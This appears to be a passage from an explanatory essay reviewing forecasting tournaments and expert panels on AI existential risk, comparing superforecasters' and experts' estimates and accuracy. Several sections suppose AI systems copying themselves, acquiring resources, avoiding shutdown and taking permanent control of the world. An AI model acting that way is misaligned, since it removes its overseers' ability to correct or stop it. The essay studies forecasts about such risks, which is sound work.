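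Dropouts may also have affected the results, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, perhaps because they had urgent work, the experts' median estimate could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

Both medians fell. The superforecasters' estimates fell slightly after months of contact with AI experts, though they should have risen if studying the arguments makes good reasoners worry. Some individuals raised their estimates, but too few to raise the median. One expert recalled convincing quite a few people that the risk was larger than they had thought, by raising points that were new to them or clearing up misreadings of the question.

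*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes the outcome as large-scale disagreement and minimal convergence. Some of the exchanges help explain why. An expert would base a forecast on *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century. A superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Such conversations repeated the same arguments without making progress. Others went better, usually when someone pointed out a specific fact the other person had missed.

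Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were partly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and that this was easier on questions where they could not be proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern could arise because participants were less disciplined about long-range forecasts or because the danger really does lie further off, so it can't show which side was reasoning badly.

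### What this means for the convergence claim

The tournament's participants were skilled, had money at stake, and had months to think and to argue with people who disagreed with them. The superforecasters neither finished with high estimates of AI risk nor moved towards them, contrary to what the high-estimate version of the claim predicts.

Selection bias makes the result a little worse for the claim. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and would rather do something else, such as crossword puzzles. If others stayed away for the same reason, superforecasters as a whole are even less worried than those who joined. Karger pointed out that the most worried experts may also have stayed away, because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. The three refusals are also weak evidence against the attention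 version of the claim, that skilled reasoners at least take the question seriously.

The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, but they were also the less independent group. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The first forecasts were private, but everyone had access to the same background material, which listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. The experts' median of 6% is therefore weak evidence that they reached similar estimates independently.

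The tournament gives more support to the action version of the claim. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. When asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. So people who thought extinction from AI had less than a 1% chance still wanted more people working on it. But the question required them to spend the money on existential risks, so their answers don't show that they would have taken it from hospitals or schools, let alone changed careers themselves.

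### Weaknesses of the test

The superforecaster who worried about groupthink was also much more concerned about AI than most of his colleagues. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met. He saw only a small part of the tournament, so other teams may have had better-qualified people. Still, if he was right, many superforecasters never heard the case for concern from someone who understood the technology well.

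One reply is that forecasting extinction from AI requires judging how governments and armies would respond to a dangerous system, as well as understanding the software. Experience in geopolitical forecasting may help more with the first task than a background in machine learning. In any case, the convergence claim is about people who reason well, so its defenders can't require them all to be engineers, though they can reasonably require that someone present the arguments to them properly.

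The shortage of time is a more serious problem than the length of the tournament suggests. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions, and Karger described the commitment as about 50 hours. Someone who divided that time evenly among 15 questions would have spent three hours and twenty minutes on whether AI would wipe out humanity. The worried superforecaster would have preferred to drop most of the questions and argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, but he found that discussion had become nearly useless after a couple of weeks.

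The format made discussion harder because participants communicated through written comments on a website, where a reply could take more than a week. One said that by then he had forgotten his own reasoning and had to go back to his notes. Another kept wishing for a call. Morris wrote that in future the institute wanted each side to show that it understood the other's arguments before trying to rebut them.

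Superforecasters also far outnumbered AI experts. On extinction from AI, 88 superforecasters and 44 experts from other fields answered, but only 27 AI experts did by the worried superforecaster's count (Hadshar gives 29). He suspected that this imbalance put mild social pressure on the AI experts. Such pressure would explain why they moved so much further than the superforecasters did, and it is a reason to be suspicious of what little convergence there was. It is a weaker explanation for the superforecasters' initial estimate of 0.5%, which they gave before speaking to anyone.

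A blogger widely read among rationalists, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, considered possible reasons to dismiss the tournament's low estimates. He didn't think poor incentives explained them. Nor did he think the participants were foolish, because both groups gave sensible answers about epidemics and the climate, where there was good data. But he doubted that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was enough for a newcomer to understand the arguments about AI. He was also unimpressed by the sceptics' reasons as the worried superforecaster had relayed them, such as that recent progress was hype or that AI could not understand causes. He still lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%.

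His complaint about time is fair, given the three hours and twenty minutes, though nobody had said beforehand how much time would be enough. His complaint about the quality of the arguments relies heavily on an account by someone who disagreed with them. The teams' documents, which Hadshar summarises, contain better arguments. Several teams argued that killing almost everyone would be extraordinarily difficult, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places who posed no threat to it. One team noted that uncontacted tribes alone include about ten thousand people, twice as many as could be left alive under FRI's definition of extinction.

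That argument is a good reason for a low estimate of extinction, but it doesn't rule out AI taking permanent control while most people survive. This would count as an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, but the tournament had no question about it. A superforecaster who answered 0.38% for extinction might have given a considerably higher number for existential catastrophe, so the tournament's figures can't be compared directly with p(doom) estimates.

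Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and many people began to take AI more seriously. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a few of the participants again in May 2023, most kept their estimates. By then FRI was also trying to fix the tournament's lack of focus with a new debate, in which 22 people argued only about AI. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes this debate.

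## Eight weeks of debate between sceptics and worried experts in 2023

The new debate ran through April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and work out in advance what evidence would change their minds. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

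The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 11 sceptics from its earlier tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and FRI expected each of them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in the effective altruist community had referred them. Several, like the superforecasters, had strong public records in short-range forecasting.

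In the tournament, participants may have had only a few hours to consider extinction from AI. This time the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. The sceptics began by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky about what advanced AI could do to the world, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views before they looked for cruxes.

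The two sides were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged properly with each other, or they might have different expectations for 2030, different expectations for the long run, or differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

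### How far the estimates moved

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave reasons that had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. The three might well have lowered their estimates just as much from following the news, without the debate.

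A fourth participant went from 65% to 55% after the discussions drew attention to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. This participant now gave such futures about 10%, the same size as the fall, so most of the change may have come from reclassifying outcomes. A fifth had learned that the arrival of modern humans was less deadly for other human species than they had thought, and the sixth gave no reason.

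Five of the sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. One sceptic multiplied their forecast by ten after considering how likely events over the next seven years were to change it. They thought there was about a 50% chance of a change, almost certainly upwards, and realised this meant their forecast was already too low.

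By the end, three sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or more, but none of them had reached the lowest estimate among the worried participants. The worried participants hadn't converged with each other either, with final estimates ranging from 2.4% to 55%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) chose the participants because they disagreed, so the initial gap doesn't measure what share of skilled reasoners worry about AI. With only 11 people on each side, a few different recruits could also have shifted the medians. In the comments on FRI's summary, one participant objected to treating the sceptics as unbiased judges when FRI had picked them for their scepticism. Another commenter replied that FRI had not selected the tournament's superforecasters this way, and that months of argument had hardly moved them either.

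The sceptics in this debate had already heard and rejected the case for concern, so they were probably harder to persuade than newcomers to a reasoning class would be. But if low estimates came mainly from too little time and poor discussion, their estimates should still have risen more.

Beliefs often change little when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in various disputes whether their collaboration had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

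### Whether each side understood the other

At the end of the debate, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The worried participants correctly reported that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for concern was mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that the worried participants were concerned about fast progress, an unsolved technical problem and companies with little incentive to be careful.

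A worried participant had argued that survival, too, would require many things to go right. A commenter on the summary noticed that no such argument appears in the sceptics' summaries. Some participants on both sides complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against a failure of engagement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, since someone can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

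Even so, it is now much harder to claim that the sceptics hadn't thought about AI risk. Eighty hours is two working weeks, longer than a CFAR workshop. A recruiter who expects a short reasoning course to make people worry about AI needs to explain why two weeks spent on AI risk itself didn't have that effect on people with excellent forecasting records.

### How to score a crux

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things by 2030. If so, they should agree more once they know what happened. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each.

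For each question, a participant gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. FRI could then work out the chance of catastrophe if it did not. Suppose Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she would put catastrophe at 28%. Her 20% has to be the weighted average of her two possible future estimates:

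0.20 = 0.35 × 0.28 + 0.65 × *p*

So *p*, her estimate if AI shows no such ability, is about 15.7%.

The value of a question is how much Alice expects the answer to improve her forecast of catastrophe under the logarithmic scoring rule. FRI calculates the improvement for each possible answer, weights it by how likely she thinks that answer is, and adds the results. A shocking event she thinks is very unlikely therefore scores low, as does a likely event that would barely change her mind. FRI then divides the total by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question scores about 2%, close to the worried group's better cruxes.

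When FRI took each person's own best question, the median score was 5.3% among worried participants and 9.5% among sceptics. No question did better partly because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or above. The average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

Some popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median person on either side would not change their estimate at all if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government made companies test AI systems before release. The forecasts suggest that it would also hardly matter if AI solved one of a list of famous open mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried participants only 10%. If it happened, the median sceptic expected their risk estimate to be 0.12%, and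 the median worried participant expected theirs to be 20%.

On other questions, people disagreed about what an event would mean for the risk. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a widely accepted theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Such a solution would lower the median worried participant's estimate of the risk to 2% but leave the median sceptic's at 0.10%. Participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten people said this would make catastrophe more likely and eight said less likely, with both opinions in each group. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people had managed to control it.

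### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. This was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, and no other question was best for more than seven.

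Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael, the pair for whom the question had a middling effect.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

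FRI combines their two forecasts of the finding by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now.

The official score uses logarithms because FRI thinks a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It measures how much each person would gain by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. For probabilities *a* and *b*, the score is (*b* − *a*) multiplied by the difference between their log odds. Blake and Yael now disagree by 0.493 on this scale. They would disagree by 0.696 if evaluators found the abilities and by 0.401 if they did not, so the expected figure is 0.466. The drop from 0.493 to 0.466 is the basis for the finding that the best shared crux would close about 5% of the gap.

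If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would barely react and Yael would become more worried, so they would disagree more. They expect to end up closer only because they both think the finding is unlikely, and without it Yael would worry less. The group medians follow a similar pattern. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gives it only a 1% chance. This crux therefore gives little reason to expect the sceptics to change their minds by 2030.

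Worried participants disagreed about whether the finding should raise or lower their estimates. One would lower their estimate from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system that openly demonstrated such abilities would probably be on our side.

These scores also depend on people knowing how events would change their estimates, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Worried participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them then lowered their estimates because of the political response to GPT-4. Worried participants were also asked what their estimates would be after AI had caused two disasters of increasing size. Their median answer was 37% when they answered quickly, but 17% when they were given an hour.

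### The next thousand years

The groups agreed more about the long run. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried participants an 88% chance, that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. These sceptics' low estimates of risk therefore don't come from a belief that powerful AI won't be built this century.

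At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: AI causing human extinction, halving the human population, or making life so bad that people in the typical country rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
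| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the median sceptic put the chance of a bad outcome at 30%, and the median worried participant put it at 40%. (The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.) The main point of *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) is that the sceptics are worried about the long run.

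This striking result gives only limited support to the claim that skilled reasoners converge on high estimates of AI risk. Much of the sceptics' probability falls on events centuries away, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. A 20% chance of something happening between 2200 and 3023 may mean little more than that the forecaster doesn't know. The list also includes outcomes well short of existential catastrophe. The sceptics were more pessimistic than the worried participants about one of these, people using AI to make life miserable by 2100, giving it a 4% chance compared with 2%. But they gave AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 a 0.02% chance, while the worried participants gave it 12%.

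FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic 2450, while three sceptics said never. The sceptics put centuries between powerful AI and this event partly because they expected some important tasks to keep needing people, as happened with self-driving cars, and robots to improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% among the worried participants. The question doesn't measure fear directly, because someone could expect humanity to hand over control willingly and be glad of it.

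A commenter on the summary thought that FRI's definition of existential catastrophe left out about three-quarters of the AI takeovers he feared, because most of them would leave many people alive and the economy growing. FRI had also asked about one looser definition, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics put the probability of this at 1% and the worried participants at 32%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive. But neither definition covers a takeover in which most people live.

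### What counts as an extraordinary claim

The fourth explanation was that the disagreement went beyond AI. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades. The worried participants found it more extraordinary to claim that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer, given that many large mammals died out on most continents when humans arrived.

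One worried participant said the two groups differed in which outcome they treated as the default. Sceptics list the steps needed for extinction and multiply their probabilities, while worried people do the same with the steps needed for survival. If each list has five steps with a 50% chance each, the first method puts the probability of extinction at about 3% and the second at about 97%. Both calculations are correct, so skill at multiplying probabilities doesn't help anyone choose which list to write.

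The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. A commenter asked whether the worried participants trust such arguments on other subjects too. If they do so only for AI, this looks more like special pleading than a worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know the answer, but they would like to study the question in other debates and check whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts.

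### Whose change of mind would count

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates, the median worried participant would lower theirs to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. The worried participants would give some weight to a change among superforecasters, but less than to one among alignment researchers.

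Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple conformity. They think participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible when a subject is too large for one person to master, but it makes the judgements within each group less independent. If all 11 worried participants lowered their estimates in 2030, most of them might just be following three alignment researchers, and the sceptics might likewise follow their fellow superforecasters. During the project, for example, one sceptic doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher, and gave "Wisdom of the crowds" as the reason.

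## How the 2022 forecasts had fared by 2025

Nobody can score the tournament's extinction forecasts for decades, but 38 of its shorter-range questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the scores that September, making it possible to check whether the most accurate participants were also the most or the least worried about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions in total, probably because many of the tournament's 59 questions asked about several dates. The resolved ones covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

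### What the forecasters got wrong

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each of four questions, three of which concern benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
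| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win gold at the Olympiad in 2035, ten years later than it happened. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on all four questions, but they too had given each outcome less than a 50% chance.

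On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

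In both fields, the specialists had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, so one group's temperament doesn't explain the pattern. People may tend to overestimate how fast their own field will move, and the AI experts may have done better because AI moved very fast rather than because they had better judgment.

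Across all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate, which the Forecasting Research Institute calls "overall performance parity". The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of a class and the third percentile.

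Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules, because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

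That improvement may not be a good reason to trust the tournament's combined estimate of AI risk over any one person's. Superforecasters far outnumbered AI experts, so a median of both groups would sit much closer to the superforecasters' figure.

### No link between accuracy and worry

The most important result for the recruiting claim is that individual participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had no statistically significant correlation with any of their long-run risk estimates. All the correlations were close to zero. FRI also divided the participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of risk by 2100.

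Once FRI could measure accuracy against real events, the superforecasters were no better than experts answering questions in their own fields, and the more accurate participants were no less worried than the rest. These results remove an argument that sceptics about AI risk could have drawn from the tournament, that better forecasters see less danger. That conclusion was natural because the superforecasters had better records and gave lower estimates than the experts, and within both groups the people who best predicted others' answers also gave lower estimates.

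The more accurate participants were no more worried about AI risk than the rest. If they had been more worried, that would have supported the claim that skilled reasoners converge on high estimates, so this result counts against it.

The test was weak, though. Even if FRI scored all 169 participants, a correlation would need to be about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant. Scores on 38 questions also contain a lot of luck, which hides real relationships. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as about 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation FRI could detect. The result is therefore evidence against a strong link in either direction, but a modest one is still possible.

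The range of skill was also narrow, since the comparison with the public shows that almost everyone in the tournament was already good at forecasting. A link between reasoning and worry could exist among people in general and disappear among the top few per cent, much as height matters a great deal for getting into professional basketball but less for who does well there. The tournament doesn't show that beginners who improve become more worried, so a recruiter teaching beginners could cite this possibility only as an excuse for the missing evidence.

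The more accurate participants did not tend to give lower estimates of extinction risk, even though the test should have favoured sceptics. Predicting no change worked well on these questions, so participants who expected little change should have done well too, and such people would probably give low estimates of extinction risk.

It is also unclear how well a good score on these questions predicts accuracy about extinction in 2100. Similarly, AI systems now match the best human forecasters, but according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers still need to learn how the systems' success declines on less traditional kinds of question. A 2026 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, goes further and argues that nobody's estimate of existential risk from AI is based on a validated model or method. If that is right, we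 would have learned little from a correlation even if FRI had found one.

### Whether the AI questions should count for more

People who worry about AI can reasonably reply that accuracy on the price of hydrogen seems irrelevant to judgement about AI. On the relevant questions, the superforecasters did badly, underestimating AI progress. A person who expects AI to improve slowly has an obvious reason to think it won't kill everyone this century. If the superforecasters were wrong about the pace, perhaps their low estimates of risk rest on the same mistake.

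The pooled scores could even hide the pattern this argument predicts. The experts did better on AI and worse on climate, and these differences may have partly cancelled out. A correlation from the AI questions alone might look different, but it would be very noisy because there were so few of them.

The superforecasters' written reasons partly support the argument. Several teams doubted that AI would keep improving with more computing power and data, and thought new breakthroughs would be necessary. The results up to 2025 count against that view. But other teams argued that people in remote places would be hard to kill, and AI's gold-medal performance in mathematics has little bearing on that.

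In FRI's survey after the tournament, participants also gave estimates for 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would arrive by 2070. The figures Hadshar reports give a rough measure of how much the pace of AI matters.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
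| Extinction, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

(The first row differs from the tournament's main figures because it includes only people who answered the later survey.)

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, so their views about timing explain part of their low number, but not most of the disagreement. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times after it. In percentage points, the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 because the experts' estimate also rose.

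Accepting AGI by 2070 is also a much bigger concession than admitting that AI beat expectations on four tests. By their own figures, the surprises up to 2025 should therefore move the superforecasters some of the way from 0.225% towards 1%. This estimate may be too low, because the assumption allows AGI to arrive as late as 2070, leaving only 30 years for anything to go wrong before 2100. Superforecasters who became convinced that AGI would arrive by 2030 might put the risk well above 1%.

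More worryingly, superforecasters who misjudged the progress of AI may also misjudge its consequences, so their answers about a world with AGI may be unreliable too. But the AI experts also underestimated progress, and they had no advantage in other contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised. In the first, in 2021, professional forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on MATH and MMLU. In the second, forecasters again underestimated progress, this time up to 2023, but AI experts underestimated it even more.

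Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy examined an earlier AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, though the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. The size and direction of the error seem to depend on the year and on which questions the organisers chose.

### A later check with AI questions only

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is closer to the test the worried side would want. It covers 421 people who forecast how AI would develop during 2025. They came mainly through a newsletter and social media posts, and many were early in AI careers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

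This worried group forecast several benchmarks well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of hacking skills was too low, at 62% compared with an actual score of 82%. Their forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies was far too low, at $16 billion compared with an actual $30.4 billion. They overestimated by a factor of about three how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

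The results make it hard to argue that people who worry about AI are just bad at forecasting it. They don't show that such people forecast it better than superforecasters, because this group made its forecasts after ChatGPT's release and looked one year ahead, while the tournament's participants made theirs before the release and looked up to three years ahead.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected these machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The later group did slightly better on the benchmarks related to AI research, but a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). If people who expect very fast progress had better judgement about AI, the first group should have done better. Epoch AI did not report whether the more worried forecasters were more accurate, which would have been a more useful comparison here.

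### How much four surprises can prove

The results of the tournament's four AI questions favour the experts' picture of AI progress, but how strongly depends on how closely the outcomes are related. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and assume the four outcomes were independent, we can multiply the probabilities in the first table. The superforecasters would then have given the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour.

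The outcomes are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. The truth is probably nearer the opposite extreme, in which any AI good enough for Olympiad gold was certain to reach the other three scores as well. In that case, the chance of all four is just the chance of gold, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, and the factor falls to about 3.7. A reader who began with even odds on which group had the better picture of AI progress would then end up about 79% confident in the experts, compared with about 98% if the outcomes were independent.

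Either way, the AI experts were less wrong about how quickly AI would improve on tests, mostly in reading and mathematics, so any low estimate of risk that depends on slow progress deserves less weight. The results don't show whether very capable AI would be dangerous, which was the larger part of the disagreement between the groups. In the 2023 debate, most of the sceptics expected powerful AI this century but still put the chance of catastrophe at around 0.1%.

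Early signs suggest that being surprised did not make superforecasters much more worried. METR (2025) reports a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in which the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, compared with 20% for the median expert. The superforecasters' p(doom) for 2100 was 0.15%, though the organisers had asked for an intuitive impression, not a careful forecast. By 2026, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters expected one milestone in software work two years sooner than experts did, so expecting slow progress can no longer explain every low estimate.

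### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Others concern the arrival of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, labor force participation in richer countries, and the share of the American economy from software and information services. The answers would be better evidence than benchmarks of whether AI is transforming the world outside the laboratory.

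There are also questions about global temperature, green hydrogen, carbon capture, solar and wind power, international health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute staff will be able to use forecasts up to eight years old to check again whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views on long-run risk. Simple rules may work less well over that period.

The AI experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If no such catastrophe happens, both groups will score almost perfectly, so these forecasts will probably not show which group judged the risk better.

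## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and forecasts by AI models

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament were much more worried than the superforecasters, but there were only about 30 of them, and FRI had found its experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk. A larger group, recruited differently, could help show whether knowing about AI makes people worry or whether the tournament happened to attract worried experts. In June 2025 FRI started surveying such a group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month FRI asks the same people questions about AI, and the survey is due to run until 2028.

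Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts, made up of 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Some of the policy experts come from organisations with close links to effective altruism, such as GovAI, but most of the panel was recruited from outside that movement.

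Experts' professions seem to make little difference, at least to their forecasts of AI progress. In the first three waves, FRI made 408 comparisons between the four professions and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people at AI companies.

### Catastrophe and the pace of progress

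In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, defined as in the tournament by the death of 10% of humanity. It also asked for forecasts that assumed either slow progress up to 2030, with AI still just a capable assistant, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the medians.

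| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 0.88% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2.4% | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The scenario figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the superforecasters' figures come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article. According to Insider.gr, both groups roughly doubled their estimates when assuming rapid progress. That would put the superforecasters at about 5% by 2100, still half the experts' figure. As in 2022, the groups would disagree about the risk even if they agreed about the technology.

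How much weight the 10% deserves depends on the probability of rapid progress. After the early waves, FRI reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was.

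FRI corrected its report in November 2025, and it now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. That predicted share is not the probability that the scenario will occur. Suppose Ann is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid. Ben thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Ben's expected share is also 23%, so the two might give the same answer, even though Ann sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The correction doesn't affect the catastrophe medians, because FRI asked for those probabilities directly.

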